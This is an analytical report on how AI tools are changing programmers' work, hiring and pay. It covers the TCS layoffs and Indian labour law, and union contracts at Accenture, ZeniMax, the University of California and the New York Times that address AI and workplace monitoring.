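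Salaried programmers also have more checking to do, but there is little evidence that they work longer hours. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in hours in Danish records, though official hours may not include unpaid overtime.

Some employers have made AI use compulsory. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI well was now a basic expectation and would be part of performance reviews. Teams that wanted more people first had to show why AI could not do the work. In August 2025, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had dismissed engineers who had not tried the company's AI tools and had no good reason. These policies gave programmers less say over how they worked, but two companies are too few to show how common such policies are.

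Monitoring matters more when employers can use the recordings to train AI, as Meta does with its employees' keystrokes. Monitoring is also in dispute at the New York Times.

### A union contract for Google's contract staff

Accenture, a consulting company, employs the writers and design analysts who produce help pages for Google. They launched a union drive in June 2023, and most of the original group lost their jobs that year. The 25 or so who remained approved a contract in December 2024, according to Fortune.

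Accenture and the Alphabet Workers Union's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* took effect on 1 January 2025 and deals with several parts of precarious work:

- **Job cuts.** Anyone whose position Accenture eliminates gets 30 days' written notice, then six weeks on regular pay to look for another job.
- **Monitoring.** Accenture may not use keystroke or mouse monitoring to track or assess employees.
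- **Tools.** Two employees and two managers meet every quarter to discuss the software that staff use, and Accenture must make a good-faith effort to respond to feedback.
- **New technology.** Accenture must assign the group's work to its members, even if new technology changes how they do it.

The contract does not prevent job losses from AI. Accenture keeps the right to set the size of the workforce and eliminate jobs, except where another clause limits it. The technology clause would probably stop Accenture from giving the same help pages to non-union staff who use AI, but probably not from cutting writers if AI let half of them produce the same pages. An arbitrator would have to decide, because the contract does not name AI.

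Tahlia Kirk, a union negotiator, told Bloomberg that the tools clause should curb the misuse of AI, but the clause only requires managers to listen and respond. Alphabet, Google's parent, can decide whether the work exists but is not a party to the contract. The US National Labor Relations Board ruled that Alphabet was a joint employer and had to negotiate, but Alphabet refused. The contract covers no programmers, so it is a model for software staff but does not protect them. It runs until 1 January 2027 and renews for a year unless either side gives 60 days' notice.

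### The work that juniors learned from

The loss of simple coding tasks could damage careers as well as hiring, because beginners learn from those tasks. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed 14 people in March 2026 in South Korea, where many large companies have stopped recruiting graduates in yearly groups. Eight were students or recent graduates heading for software careers, and six were engineers with at least six years' experience. The researchers coded the transcripts by theme, a method suited to learning how something happens but not how often.

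Most of the senior engineers said they now do small jobs themselves with AI, such as fixing minor bugs and writing routine code, instead of giving them to a junior. A start-up founder had dismissed many juniors in late 2025 and noticed no effect on output. He asked what a junior could do better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won, about $70. But he had learned his trade by doing this kind of work as a part-time developer, and he worried about who would become the next generation of seniors.

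The students described a similar loss at university. One got the same grade in two related courses but felt he had learned much more in the one where he had studied without AI. The other had mainly made him better at using ChatGPT. He had tried to do assignments alone but gave up when classmates who used AI got nearly perfect scores. Several students and seniors said that juniors no longer learn from their own mistakes what not to do.

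Yu and Moon found their interviewees through personal and professional networks, and none of the eight juniors had a permanent job in the industry. The evidence that juniors get less useful work therefore comes only from their potential bosses. One senior at a large company disagreed, saying that juniors there did much the same work as before, but now with AI. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training protects juniors at large firms, but six seniors are too few to test this.

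Companies can preserve this training. One team starts new engineers with a tiny change, such as adding a missing full stop, which they take through review and release to customers. The tasks then get larger until the newcomers have to find a problem themselves. This takes senior engineers' time, and a firm may not recover the expense if the junior leaves for a competitor.

### Deskilling and the case against it

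The argument that AI makes skilled workers easier to replace goes back to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman, an American Marxist and former industrial craftsman, argued that managers reserve the planning of work for a few people and divide its execution into simple steps that lower-paid workers can do under closer supervision. Workers then understand less of the process and have less bargaining power. Nuno Teles applies this argument to AI in the Jacobin article *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026). He accepts that AI may create more jobs than it destroys in the short term, but expects employers to use it to deskill work and hold down wages.

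Hiring at software companies does not fit Braverman's account of deskilling well. In his account, managers replace expensive skilled workers with cheap unskilled ones, but firms that adopted Copilot hired fewer beginners and looked for more experience in the engineers they did hire. Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* that job adverts in AI-exposed occupations increased. Requirements narrowed to a more technical core, but employers also asked for more judgment and leadership. Deskilling describes freelance repair work and the students' experience better than it describes the jobs of senior engineers.

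Workers can lose bargaining power without losing skills. Tan and Redwine say that tech workers' power has declined since 2022. Tan attributes the decline to higher interest rates and employers' hostility to staff activism, saying that employers became less willing to spend on staff and set out to "reset the balance of power". AI could weaken workers further by reducing vacancies, but the decline began before most firms used it.

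The opposing case relies on ADP's payroll records, which show steady base pay and growing employment of experienced developers. These findings are strong evidence against the claim that AI has already reduced the pay of salaried programmers. But the sample leaves out freelancers, part-time workers and graduates who never found a job.

AI also helps small firms that could not afford a programmer. Chin and colleagues cite OpenAI research on work-related ChatGPT messages that involve the tasks of a particular occupation. In 43.5% of these messages, the task traditionally belonged to an occupation other than the user's. A shop owner who builds a booking page with ChatGPT saves money, but a freelancer may lose the job. If the owner would never have hired anyone, no freelancer loses work, and one may gain some when the page needs repair. Total payments to freelancers for each type of work would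 help show which effect is larger, but Chin and colleagues report only shares of posts.

Of the five parts, the evidence of decline is strongest for prospects, mainly those of beginners. Firms that adopted AI hired fewer juniors, and clients posted fewer novice jobs even in fields where AI helps. Contract and pay conditions have worsened for freelancers who sell short, simple tasks, most clearly in writing, while larger technical projects have held up better. The evidence on control consists of company policies and interviews. There is almost no evidence that AI has made programmers' hours less predictable, and no good evidence that it is leading employers to turn permanent programming jobs into contract work.

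## Job cuts at Tata Consultancy Services in India

Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest private employer, writes, tests and maintains software for other companies, many of them in the United States and Europe. Even its permanent programming jobs can depend on a steady supply of contracts. In July 2025 it announced the largest layoffs in its history, about 12,000 people. The Copilot study found no shift of hiring to India, but it counted only firms' own staff there, not workers at the outsourcing companies they pay.

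### Why saved hours cost an outsourcer money

India's outsourcing industry employed 5.67 million people in March 2025 and accounted for over 7% of the country's GDP, according to Reuters' *India tech giant TCS layoffs herald AI shakeup* (2025). The large firms hire thousands of engineering graduates a year, train them and charge clients for their time. Between projects, engineers wait on the "bench", where they draw a salary but bring in no revenue. A bench lets a firm start new projects quickly, but a long one reduces profit.

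Suppose an outsourcer employs 100 engineers who each bill 1,800 hours a year at $30 an hour. Its revenue is $5.4 million, or $54,000 per engineer. For comparison, TCS had revenue of $7.6 billion in the quarter to September 2026 (Reuters, 2026), or about $51,000 a year per employee. Each engineer costs the outsourcer $40,000 in pay and overheads, so its profit is $1.4 million. A software product firm has the same staff and costs but earns its $5.4 million from licences. AI then cuts the hours each project needs by 20% at both firms.

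| Situation | Outsourcer's profit | Product firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| After AI, all 100 engineers stay | $0.32 million | $1.4 million |
| After AI, 20 engineers leave | $1.12 million | $2.2 million |

If AI cuts the hours a project takes by 20%, an outsourcer that bills by the hour loses revenue on each project. To keep all its staff busy, it needs 25% more projects, which is the increase an elasticity of demand of 1 would bring. A company that sells its own software can cut costs or have the same staff build more.

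In practice, an outsourcer on a fixed-price project keeps the saving, at least until the client renews, and the product firm may have to cut its prices if rivals use the same tools. But clients are already asking outsourcers for a share of the saving. Akshat Agarwal, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, wrote in a note quoted by Reuters that clients' demands require firms to do more work with the same staff or the same work with fewer.

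### What management said in July 2025

On 27 July 2025, TCS said it would cut about 2% of its staff, mainly in middle and senior grades, during the financial year ending in March 2026. Two percent of its 613,069 employees is 12,261, the figure given in The Week's *Summoned TCS for consultation on layoffs* (2025). Its workforce had grown by 5,000 in the previous quarter.

The chief executive, K Krithivasan, denied that AI had made the staff unnecessary. "This is not because of AI giving some 20% productivity gains," he said in an interview quoted in Reuters' *India's new IT playbook begins with layoffs* (2025). He blamed mismatched skills and failed attempts to find people new roles. But the company, in its statement, linked the cuts to a reorganisation that included deploying AI at scale, and it did not answer when Reuters asked how many of the layoffs were connected to AI.

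Both accounts could be true. If clients stop paying for manual testing because software now does it, the testers' skills no longer match the available work, even if nobody at TCS has become 20% more productive. Krithivasan's denial is therefore weak evidence that AI played no part. Rival firms provide better evidence against AI as the main cause. They had access to the same tools, but *TCS layoffs and the ghosts of past*, a newsletter from the brokerage Zerodha, notes that Infosys, HCLTech and Tech Mahindra made no cuts on this scale.

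The cuts also affected different workers from those in the American studies, where beginners lost out and experienced staff did not. Many senior staff at an outsourcer manage teams rather than write code, and they are expensive to keep between projects. Industry experts told Reuters that the most vulnerable were managers with little technical knowledge, software testers and basic infrastructure support staff. Gaurav Vasu, founder of the research firm UnearthInsight, predicted that 400,000 to 500,000 people across the sector could lose their jobs within two to three years, about 70% of them with 4 to 12 years' experience.

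### The fall of 19,755

In the quarter to September 2025, TCS's headcount fell by 19,755 to 593,314, which Bloomberg's *AI Push Drives Record Job Cuts at Top India Private Employer TCS* (2025) called the company's steepest cut ever. Sudeep Kunnumal, its head of human resources, said TCS had "released" about 6,000 people and was halfway through its plan, according to The Wire's *TCS Sheds Nearly 20000 Jobs in Q2 Surpassing Its Earlier Layoff Plan*. TCS booked a restructuring cost of 11.35 billion rupees, roughly $130 million. That would be about $21,000 for each person released, or less if the sum also covered people who had yet to leave.

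Ordinary resignations could explain most of the fall, though journalists and unions have often described all of it as layoffs. Dhruvaraj (2026) reported a yearly attrition rate of 13.3% in *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*. At that rate, about 20,000 people leave TCS in a normal quarter. If the company released 6,000 more and hired only about 6,000, its headcount would fall by about 20,000.

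These figures don't show how many of the resignations were voluntary, which the unions dispute. Rediff's *TCS slammed for 'downplaying large scale layoffs'; headcount falls by 19,755* (2025) reports that the Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate (NITES), a body of IT workers, accused TCS of under-reporting its layoffs. Another union, UNITE, put the eventual total at up to 30,000. People Matters' *TCS denies union claim of 30,000 layoffs amid nationwide protests* reports that TCS rejected that figure and repeated its own.

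### Thirty-five days on the bench

TCS introduced a limit on bench time, the days an employee spends without a project, on 12 June 2025, six weeks before the layoffs. Employees must bill clients for at least 225 days a year and can spend no more than 35 on the bench. Those who miss the target risk their pay, promotion, postings abroad and jobs, according to NDTV's *TCS Tightens Bench Policy, Minimum 225-Day Billing Now Mandatory* (2025). The two limits add up to 260 days, about the number of weekdays in a year. Unless TCS counts leave and public holidays separately, someone who takes 20 days off can spend only 15 on the bench.

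Under the rule, engineers bear part of the cost of gaps between client contracts, as freelancers do, where the company used to bear it. This makes their work more precarious even though they remain on permanent contracts.

Employees said managers used the rule to make them resign. More than 100 people in Bengaluru had contacted unions within about a week, according to South First's *Forced resignations, unfair bench policy* (2025). One employee had worked on assignments for almost a year before TCS moved them to the bench in June. The employee then received an email describing their lack of a project as "a matter of concern" and summoning them to an in-person meeting. Employees alleged that managers at such meetings threatened to dismiss them if they did not resign, and warned that refusing could damage their careers. Others said an average performance rating had put them at risk.

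These accounts are anonymous and come mostly through unions, so they are poor evidence of how common the practice was. The email, which South First's reporter saw, confirms the meetings but not the threats. TCS promised affected staff appropriate benefits, counselling and help finding work.

### Hiring since the cuts

TCS's workforce has been growing again since early 2026. It had 598,056 employees at the end of September, about 4,700 more than a year earlier but 15,000 fewer than before the layoffs. The five largest Indian IT firms together added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, against 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026).

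Graduate hiring has also continued. TCS hired 10,000 graduates in the September quarter (Business Standard, *TCS onboards 10,000 freshers in Q2 FY27; plans to hire on demand*, 2026) and expects to hire 25,000 over the financial year. Infosys hired 8,000 of its target of 20,000 in six months. Wipro, the only one of the five whose headcount fell sharply in the September quarter, had hired just 1,000 but aimed to at least match the previous year's 7,500.

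Revenue and headcount still move roughly together. Vasu called growth "largely still linear", with staff numbers on course to rise 3–4% and industry revenue 2–4%. At TCS, revenue rose 2.8% in the year to September 2026, after adjusting for exchange rates, and headcount rose 0.8%. The difference is small, and TCS also hired more subcontractors, who are not in the headcount. Its finance chief, Samir Seksaria, told analysts that the company had deliberately "invested in a higher bench", little more than a year after it limited how long staff could go without a project.

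Vasu's forecast of mass layoffs has not come true at the largest firms, though it runs to 2028 and covers the whole sector. However, Neeti Sharma of the staffing company TeamLease Digital told Business Standard that firms were laying off more people with 5 to 12 years' experience in application maintenance, manual testing and basic support than they were replacing. Hiring for AI, cloud and security roles was growing about 16% a year, while IT hiring overall was down 3%. Another staffing firm, Xpheno, reported a 3% fall in headcount at major Indian IT companies in 2026, according to the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). This conflicts with the companies' own figures, which are more reliable for the five largest.

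Management expects the link between staff and revenue to weaken. In June 2026 the chairman, N Chandrasekaran, predicted that TCS would have as many AI agents as human employees within three years and slow its hiring, according to India TV News' *TCS expects AI Agents to match human workforce within 3 years* (2026). A month later the company was planning up to 8,900 AI jobs, according to Business Today's *TCS plans up to 8,900 AI jobs as it explores AI acquisitions* (2026).

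### Complaints in Bengaluru and Pune

The Karnataka State IT/ITeS Employees Union (KITU), one of two organisations that led the response, filed an industrial dispute on 29 July 2025. It accused TCS of illegal mass layoffs and demanded that the state prosecute the company's managers. Karnataka's labour minister, Santosh Lad, said TCS had not told his department about the cuts. Officials summoned the company to conciliation, in which a labour officer tries to bring the sides to an agreement but cannot impose one.

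The first meeting, on 6 August, ended without a clear outcome, and TCS asked for proof of the forced resignations, according to LatestLY's *TCS Layoffs* (2025). On 15 October KITU submitted sworn statements from employees and argued that TCS had broken a ban on changing staff's conditions while a dispute is open. NDTV's *TCS, Employees' Union Hold Talks After Protests Over 20,000 Job Cuts* (2025) reported that officials had scheduled more talks for 5 November.

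NITES took its complaints to the neighbouring state of Maharashtra, alleging that TCS was coercing people into "voluntary" resignations without paying the legally required compensation. TCS called the charges inaccurate, according to Storyboard18's *TCS refutes NITES' 'mass layoff' charge, calls it 'mischievous' 'inaccurate'*. The labour commissioner in Pune summoned the company for 18 November. HRKatha's *Fresh wave of layoffs at TCS Pune sparks complaints* (2025) reported that at a hearing that month TCS asked for more time to reply in writing, and that the company had just dismissed another 365 people in the city. Press coverage of both proceedings stops around then and reports no ruling in either.

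### Whether an engineer is a "workman"

Indian law gives only "workmen" strong protection against retrenchment, which means almost any dismissal that is not a disciplinary punishment. The Industrial Disputes Act of 1947 defined workmen by the work they do. Skilled, technical and clerical workers qualify at any salary, but managers do not, nor do supervisors paid above a low threshold. An engineer who mainly writes code therefore has a good claim to protection, while a team leader who mostly assigns and reviews work probably has none. TCS aimed its cuts at the middle and senior grades, where employees have the weakest claim.

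Engineers have won cases against TCS over their dismissals, but the process can take years. TCS dismissed Thirumalai Selvan Shanmugam for underperformance in 2015, and a Chennai labour court ordered the company to take him back seven years later, as Kumar recounts in *Can an IT sector employee be classified as a workman?*. In another Chennai case, which bears directly on the bench rule, the court reinstated a TCS employee who had gone more than 700 days without a project, because the company could not prove that she had failed to update her skills, according to HRKatha.

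Resignation does not count as retrenchment, so an employer owes no notice or compensation to an employee who resigns. However, a Bengaluru court held that a coerced resignation is not valid and ordered Wipro to reinstate an employee with back pay from March 2018, HRKatha reported. The employee has to prove the coercion, which is difficult if it happened in a private meeting.

KITU relied on two sections of the 1947 Act, according to the newspaper Deshabhimani. Section 25F requires notice and compensation, and section 25N requires larger employers to get government permission before they retrench staff. The permission claim is weaker because section 25L limits that requirement to factories, mines and plantations, and a software office is hard to classify as any of these. Even if KITU's engineers had won completely, the cuts would probably still have gone ahead, at a higher cost.

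### The new labour code

On 21 November 2025, in the middle of the dispute, the Industrial Relations Code replaced the 1947 Act. The government's press office, in PIB's *Industrial Relations Code, 2020* (2025), describes several changes that matter to IT staff:

- **Coverage.** The law now calls workmen "workers" and covers supervisors who earn up to 18,000 rupees a month. That is less than $200, so it brings in few supervisors at IT companies.
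- **Permission.** Employers now need permission for retrenchment only from 300 workers, up from 100. The code appears to keep the old limit to factories, mines and plantations, so the change should matter little to software staff.
- **Retraining money.** An employer must pay 15 days' wages for each retrenched worker into a reskilling fund, which passes the money to the worker.
- **Tribunals.** If conciliation fails, the parties can go straight to a tribunal without waiting for officials to refer the case.
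- **Strikes.** Unions must give 14 days' notice and cannot strike during conciliation, so a complaint like KITU's would rule out a strike while talks continue.

The fund is the only new benefit aimed at workers whose jobs are cut, and half a month's pay is too little to retrain a tester as a cloud engineer. Direct access to tribunals could help them more, but the central government's detailed rules were not yet in force in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *New Labour Codes usher in a new era of compliance*.

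An early test of the new code came in July 2026, when the American healthcare company CorroHealth dismissed about 900 medical coding staff in the state of Kerala. The workers, who turn medical records into billing codes, said they had received no notice (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Kerala Govt Intervenes After Mass Layoffs at Kochi Healthcare Firm*). Within days, Kerala's High Court sent the company, the staff and the state to conciliation under the code (Jennath, 2026, *CorroHealth Mass Lay Off*). Conciliation was also the first step in the TCS case.

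### What the unions won without recognition

Neither KITU nor NITES had the right to bargain for TCS's staff. TCS met KITU because labour officials summoned it, and had no duty to offer anything. The unions did not reverse the layoffs, and there is no sign that they changed the number of jobs cut. TCS had already promised severance pay and counselling in its original announcement, which People Matters quoted, so the unions did not secure those either.

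Employee groups did better on narrower complaints. Before the layoffs, NITES had written to the labour ministry about some 600 experienced recruits whose start dates TCS had postponed indefinitely, many of whom had already left other jobs. TCS then said it had deferred the offers, not revoked them, according to People Matters. In mid-October, though, protesters said that more than 500 people were still waiting. People Matters' *Employee wins layoff claim against TCS, gets full gratuity after labour action* reports that Mumbai's labour office made TCS pay full gratuity, a lump sum for long service, to a man who said it had forced him to resign while he was on emergency leave. KITU also ran a help desk and turned workers' private accounts into sworn evidence that a tribunal could use.

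The new code gives unions a route to recognition that they previously lacked. A union with 51% of the workers in an establishment becomes the sole negotiator, and if none reaches 51%, every union with at least 20% gets a seat on a negotiating council. When KITU opened its dispute, it had filed complaints for 15 former TCS employees and heard from about 100 more.

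## Two American union contracts: ZeniMax and the University of California

The unions at TCS could complain to labour officials but had no right to negotiate for the company's staff. In the United States, a union that wins a majority in a workplace gets that right. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) has used it to negotiate two contracts that cover technology workers, one at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, and one at the University of California (UC), where the CWA's local union is University Professional and Technical Employees (UPTE). The ZeniMax contract has an article on AI but lets the company lay people off, while the UC contract makes layoffs harder but appears to have no article on AI.

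### What an American employer has to negotiate

Collective bargaining in the United States starts with a bargaining unit, a group of jobs similar enough for one union to represent. If most workers in the unit choose a union, it negotiates for all of them, including those who voted against it. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 sets the rules for private companies. State law covers state universities, and California's law dates from 1979. California's Public Employment Relations Board (PERB) enforces that law, according to its *Findings Report and Advisory Recommendations* (2025).

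The employer must bargain in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions, but it does not have to agree to anything. If talks reach a deadlock, a private employer can usually impose its final offer, and the workers can strike. A worker or union that believes the employer has broken a signed contract can file a grievance. If managers and the union cannot settle it, an arbitrator makes a decision that is normally binding.

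Decisions to automate often fall outside an employer's duty to bargain. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that a company had to bargain before giving its maintenance workers' jobs to a contractor. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote that the ruling created no duty to bargain over investment in labour-saving machinery. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Court held that an employer could close part of its business for economic reasons without bargaining over the decision, but had to bargain over its effects.

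The boundary is still uncertain because neither case was about automation and the outcome depends on the facts. Unions have a stronger claim to bargain over effects such as severance pay, retraining and transfers. In practice, the employer usually decides whether to buy an AI tool, and the union negotiates what happens to the people whose work it changes. A union that wants to bargain over adoption, meaning whether and how the employer introduces the tool, generally has to win that right in a contract.

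Few programmers have a union. Unions represented 4.4% of workers in computer occupations in 2025, compared with 11.2% of all workers, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. A Columbia University researcher put the figure at just under 6% for the private technology industry, which also employs people in other occupations (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*).

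### The AI article at ZeniMax

The ZeniMax union represents more than 300 quality assurance testers, who look for bugs in games such as Doom and The Elder Scrolls before release. Microsoft had agreed to stay neutral while the testers organised, and it recognised their union in January 2023 after a third party confirmed that most of them wanted it. According to CWA, the two sides reached a tentative agreement on AI in December 2023, during talks on a first contract.

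In the same month, Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, announced a partnership to discuss how to take workers' needs into account in AI. It included a neutrality framework for other groups of Microsoft workers who want a union, according to CWA District 2-13's *ZeniMax Workers Reach Agreement with Microsoft on Contractors and AI*. The partnership did not give workers a right to negotiate over AI, but it made it easier for them to form unions that could negotiate over it.

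The full contract took effect in June 2025 and runs until 30 April 2028. It was Microsoft's first union contract in the United States, as Engadget's *ZeniMax and Microsoft ratify union agreement* reported. Article 15 of CWA's *Agreement Between ZeniMax Media Inc. and Communications Workers of America* (2025) contains the terms from December 2023. It lists six principles for AI systems at work:

- **Fair.** They should treat all people fairly.
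- **Reliable and safe.** They should perform reliably and safely.
- **Private and secure.** They should respect privacy and be secure.
- **Inclusive.** They should empower everyone and engage people.
- **Transparent.** People should be able to understand them.
- **Accountable.** The people who design and deploy them should answer for how they operate.

Microsoft had already published the same six principles for its own AI products, so it gave up little by accepting them. Under the contract, testers can now also file grievances over them. None of the six mentions jobs. The closest the article comes is a statement that AI should augment "human ingenuity and capabilities" and a goal that tools should "benefit rather than harm workers".

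The article's last clause is the most useful to the union. If AI "or any other automation tools" may affect the testers' work, ZeniMax must notify the union and, if asked, bargain over the impacts. Because the clause says "may," the union does not have to prove that a tool has cost anyone a job. The clause sets no deadline for the notice, but another article requires 14 days' notice of most changes that affect jobs or working conditions, and bargaining over the effects before the changes begin. Testers can also raise concerns at a quarterly committee of union and company representatives, but the committee has no power to bargain.

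The contract is weaker than Axios's description of it, which says that AI must support workers and not replace them. A union lawyer could argue that replacing a tester harms a worker and so breaches Article 15. But an arbitrator would have to read that article alongside the one that permits layoffs, and the contract bars arbitrators from adding to its terms.

### What ZeniMax can still do

ZeniMax keeps the right to lay off testers, abolish positions and decide how work is done. In a layoff it can weigh business needs, skills and performance as well as length of service. It must give 60 days' notice on full pay and bargain over the layoff's effects if the union asks. Severance is one week's pay for every six months worked, with a minimum of four weeks and a maximum of 39, plus six months of health insurance premiums.

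These terms soften a layoff but do little to deter one. A tester with five years' service would get ten weeks' severance after the 60 days' notice. If AI had taken over the job, ZeniMax would recover that severance in saved wages about 19 weeks after giving notice, not counting the insurance premiums and the cost of the tool. Laid-off testers can join a recall list for a year, but the company decides whether to hire anyone from it.

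The contract gives testers more protection against replacement by contractors than by software. ZeniMax can give their work to outside workers only if this does not directly lead to layoffs, shorter hours or fewer positions in the unit. The clause covers work passed to "internal or external workers", so it would probably apply to a testing firm whose staff used AI, but not to an AI tool that ZeniMax ran itself.

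Temporary testers have the least protection. The company can hire them for seven to nine months to work on a project and extend their employment to a maximum of one year in total. It can then let the contract expire without paying severance, and they cannot take a dismissal to arbitration. Of the 77 contract workers who joined the unit in December 2023, 23 were due to get permanent jobs and 54 temporary ones.

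The union also has limited power to speed up a dispute or force a result. A grievance goes through three levels of management, which takes about 24 weeks if both sides use all the time allowed. The union then has up to 60 days to request arbitration, and the arbitrator should offer hearing dates within the following six months. A case could therefore take more than a year, during which a company might replace its AI tools several times. The union has agreed not to strike while the contract is in force, even over an alleged breach of labour law, so it cannot stop work if negotiations over the impact of a new tool fail. An arbitrator can enforce the duty to negotiate but cannot set the terms that the two sides failed to agree on.

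### How the university's IT unit grew to 8,400

UPTE already represented systems administrators, support analysts and network analysts at UC. In May 2026, a majority of 2,100 other technical workers voted to join them, bringing the unit to 8,400 people. The new group includes application programmers, database administrators, business systems analysts and instructional designers, according to UPTE's *2,100 UC tech workers launch the largest tech organizing drive*. UPTE calls itself the country's largest union for technology workers.

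The workers voted by signing up as union members. Belasco (2026), one of the organisers, says in *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America* that UPTE applied to PERB on 21 May to enlarge the unit. The contract will cover the new members only when the board agrees that their job titles belong in the unit, and that recognition is still to come, according to UPTE's *Join the TECH UNION at UC*. They would then get an existing contract immediately, whereas the ZeniMax testers waited almost two and a half years after recognition for their first.

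Job security was one of the workers' main concerns. In a survey by the organisers, 65% of respondents said UC had asked them to take on extra work because of staff shortages, and 22% felt secure in their jobs. Some feared that UC would give the vacant jobs to AI. People with complaints are more likely to answer a union survey, so these figures probably overstate the discontent. Pay was also a reason to join. By UPTE's count, its members' pay rose 45% between 2018 and 2026, compared with 27% for the average employee without a union.

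### Layoffs and rehiring at the university

The UC contract runs from 2025 to 2028. UPTE's members approved it in November 2025 with 98% of nearly 12,000 votes, after 17 months of negotiations, according to UPTE's *TA ratified by 98% nearly 12k votes!*. The contract's main protection is a process that UC must follow before a layoff, which includes a right to open positions. UPTE's *Learn more about our contract with the University of California* also lists priority for rehiring at every UC campus.

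For most of the negotiations, UC resisted giving staff who faced layoff a right to open positions. UPTE (2024) asked at the outset for UC to offer these staff a position instead of laying them off. After the talks deadlocked in December 2024 and mediation failed, state law allowed either side to request a fact-finding panel, whose recommendations are not binding. The panel's neutral chair, the arbitrator JC Gonzalez, recommended 60 days' notice of layoffs and letting laid-off staff choose between severance pay and rehiring rights, but no other changes. UC's July 2025 offer still included no right to open positions before a layoff, UPTE reported. After its members went on strike, the union won more on this point than the neutral chair had recommended.

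Rehiring rights at UC depend on seniority. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Layoff Options Breakdown for TX Employees*, the rules before the new contract gave laid-off technical staff preference for other UC jobs for one year if they had less than five years' seniority, two years if they had between five and ten, and three years if they had more. They also had a right to be recalled to their old job for three years. They lost both rights if they turned down two comparable offers. The new contract extends the preference to all campuses, so a programmer laid off in Merced could have priority for a job in San Diego.

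The rule on contractors is weaker than UPTE's claim to recruits, on its campaign page, that UC "can't replace employees with contractors". *Article 40 Subcontracting*, from UPTE's 2019–2024 contract, bars outside contracts that lead to layoffs of permanent staff, but allows exceptions for special expertise, greater efficiency or financial necessity. If the union objects, UC's Office of the President makes the final decision, and no arbitrator can review it.

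Someone who loses a job to a contractor has a better guarantee, because UC must offer them another position in the unit at the same campus and base pay. This would probably apply if UC hired a firm to run its help desk with AI agents, since that would be a "contract for services". It would not apply if UC gave its own programmers coding agents and then needed fewer of them, so those staff would have to rely on the general rules for layoffs.

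### Bargaining over AI without an AI clause

Belasco writes that the UC contract delivers "the ability to bargain over the deployment of AI". That ability appears to come from state law, because UPTE's summary of the contract lists no AI clause and AI was not among the 37 issues that went to the fact-finding panel. University of California's *RX — Research Support Professionals* lists 47 articles for UPTE's research staff, none on AI, although UC had yet to post the updated texts. The technical unit's previous contract had no AI article either.

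State law gives the union some influence with or without the contract, though workers without a union can't invoke it. UPTE's *Representation Resources* tells members to report any new work rule so that the union can demand that UC stop and bargain over the rule's adverse impacts. But UPTE's agreements with UC include a management-rights article under which the university keeps the power to introduce new methods, programs and equipment. The union can therefore probably negotiate over how a coding agent affects workload or job security, but not over whether UC buys one.

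UC's nurses ratified their contract in the same month as UPTE, and it gives them a role in choosing new technology, including AI (Murphy, 2025, *UPTE-CWA 9119, CNA ratify new UC contracts, secure benefits after negotiations*). UC can therefore accept a stronger clause on adoption than the one in UPTE's contract, though it may be more willing to do so when a faulty tool could harm patients.

### Clauses by strength

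The clauses in the two contracts fall into four types, from weakest to strongest.

| Type of clause | What the union can do with it | ZeniMax | University of California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Argue that a tool breaches a standard | Six principles for AI | None on AI |
| Notice | Find out about a change and respond | Required if AI may affect testers' work | 30 days for changes to remote work; no AI notice listed |
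| Duty to negotiate | Bargain over effects, without a veto | AI's impacts, on request | Effects of new rules, under state law |
| Job guarantee | Prevent a dismissal or limit it | No layoffs directly caused by contracting out | Right to open positions before layoff; priority for rehiring |

A principle is the hardest to enforce because the arbitrator has to decide what it means. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a tool is "inclusive", but usually not about whether a company sent a notice. Notice gives workers time and information but no power over the decision. A duty to negotiate is stronger because the employer has to meet the union and consider its proposals. How much the union gets depends on its bargaining power, which is low at ZeniMax while the ban on strikes is in force.

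Job guarantees are the only one of the four that can keep someone employed after AI has taken over their tasks. UC's clauses therefore help a programmer facing a layoff more than ZeniMax's AI article does, even though UC's don't mention AI. They help less if UC has few open positions, which is likely when budgets are tight or AI is reducing the need for staff in many departments at once.

Some employers offer unions less than any of these. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the university rejected a union's proposed language on AI. The memo lets Harvard use AI "in its sole discretion" and lets the union raise concerns with a joint committee. Bans on specific practices, such as the ban on keystroke monitoring in the contract for Google's help-page writers, are narrow. But they are easier to enforce than principles, because the arbitrator only has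 to decide whether the employer did what the contract forbids.

### AI monitoring at the New York Times

The largest test so far of such contracts among software staff is at the New York Times, whose Tech Guild has more than 700 members, including engineers, designers and data staff. In May 2026, their union accused the company of breaching their contract by using AI to monitor their performance, and of failing to notify the union. NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026) quotes Benjamin Harnett, a software engineer who chairs the guild's committee on generative AI, as saying that the software creates a "skewed, inaccurate picture" of their work.

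The union filed two grievances under its contract, a process that can end in arbitration. It also filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, alleging that the Times had illegally withheld information. Federal law requires employers to give unions the information they need to bargain or to enforce a contract. The union had asked on 26 March, 22 April and 6 May how the company was using AI, how it planned to use it and what this would mean for employees. It says the Times answered none of these requests.

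The Times told the New York Post that it "disagrees with the characterizations" in the grievance and would respond through the contract's process, according to Hoodline (2026). The public evidence of monitoring comes from the union, and neither filing proves a breach. The company may also have a reasonable defence if, for example, it collects data on engineers' use of AI tools to check what the tools cost and does not use the data to rate anyone.

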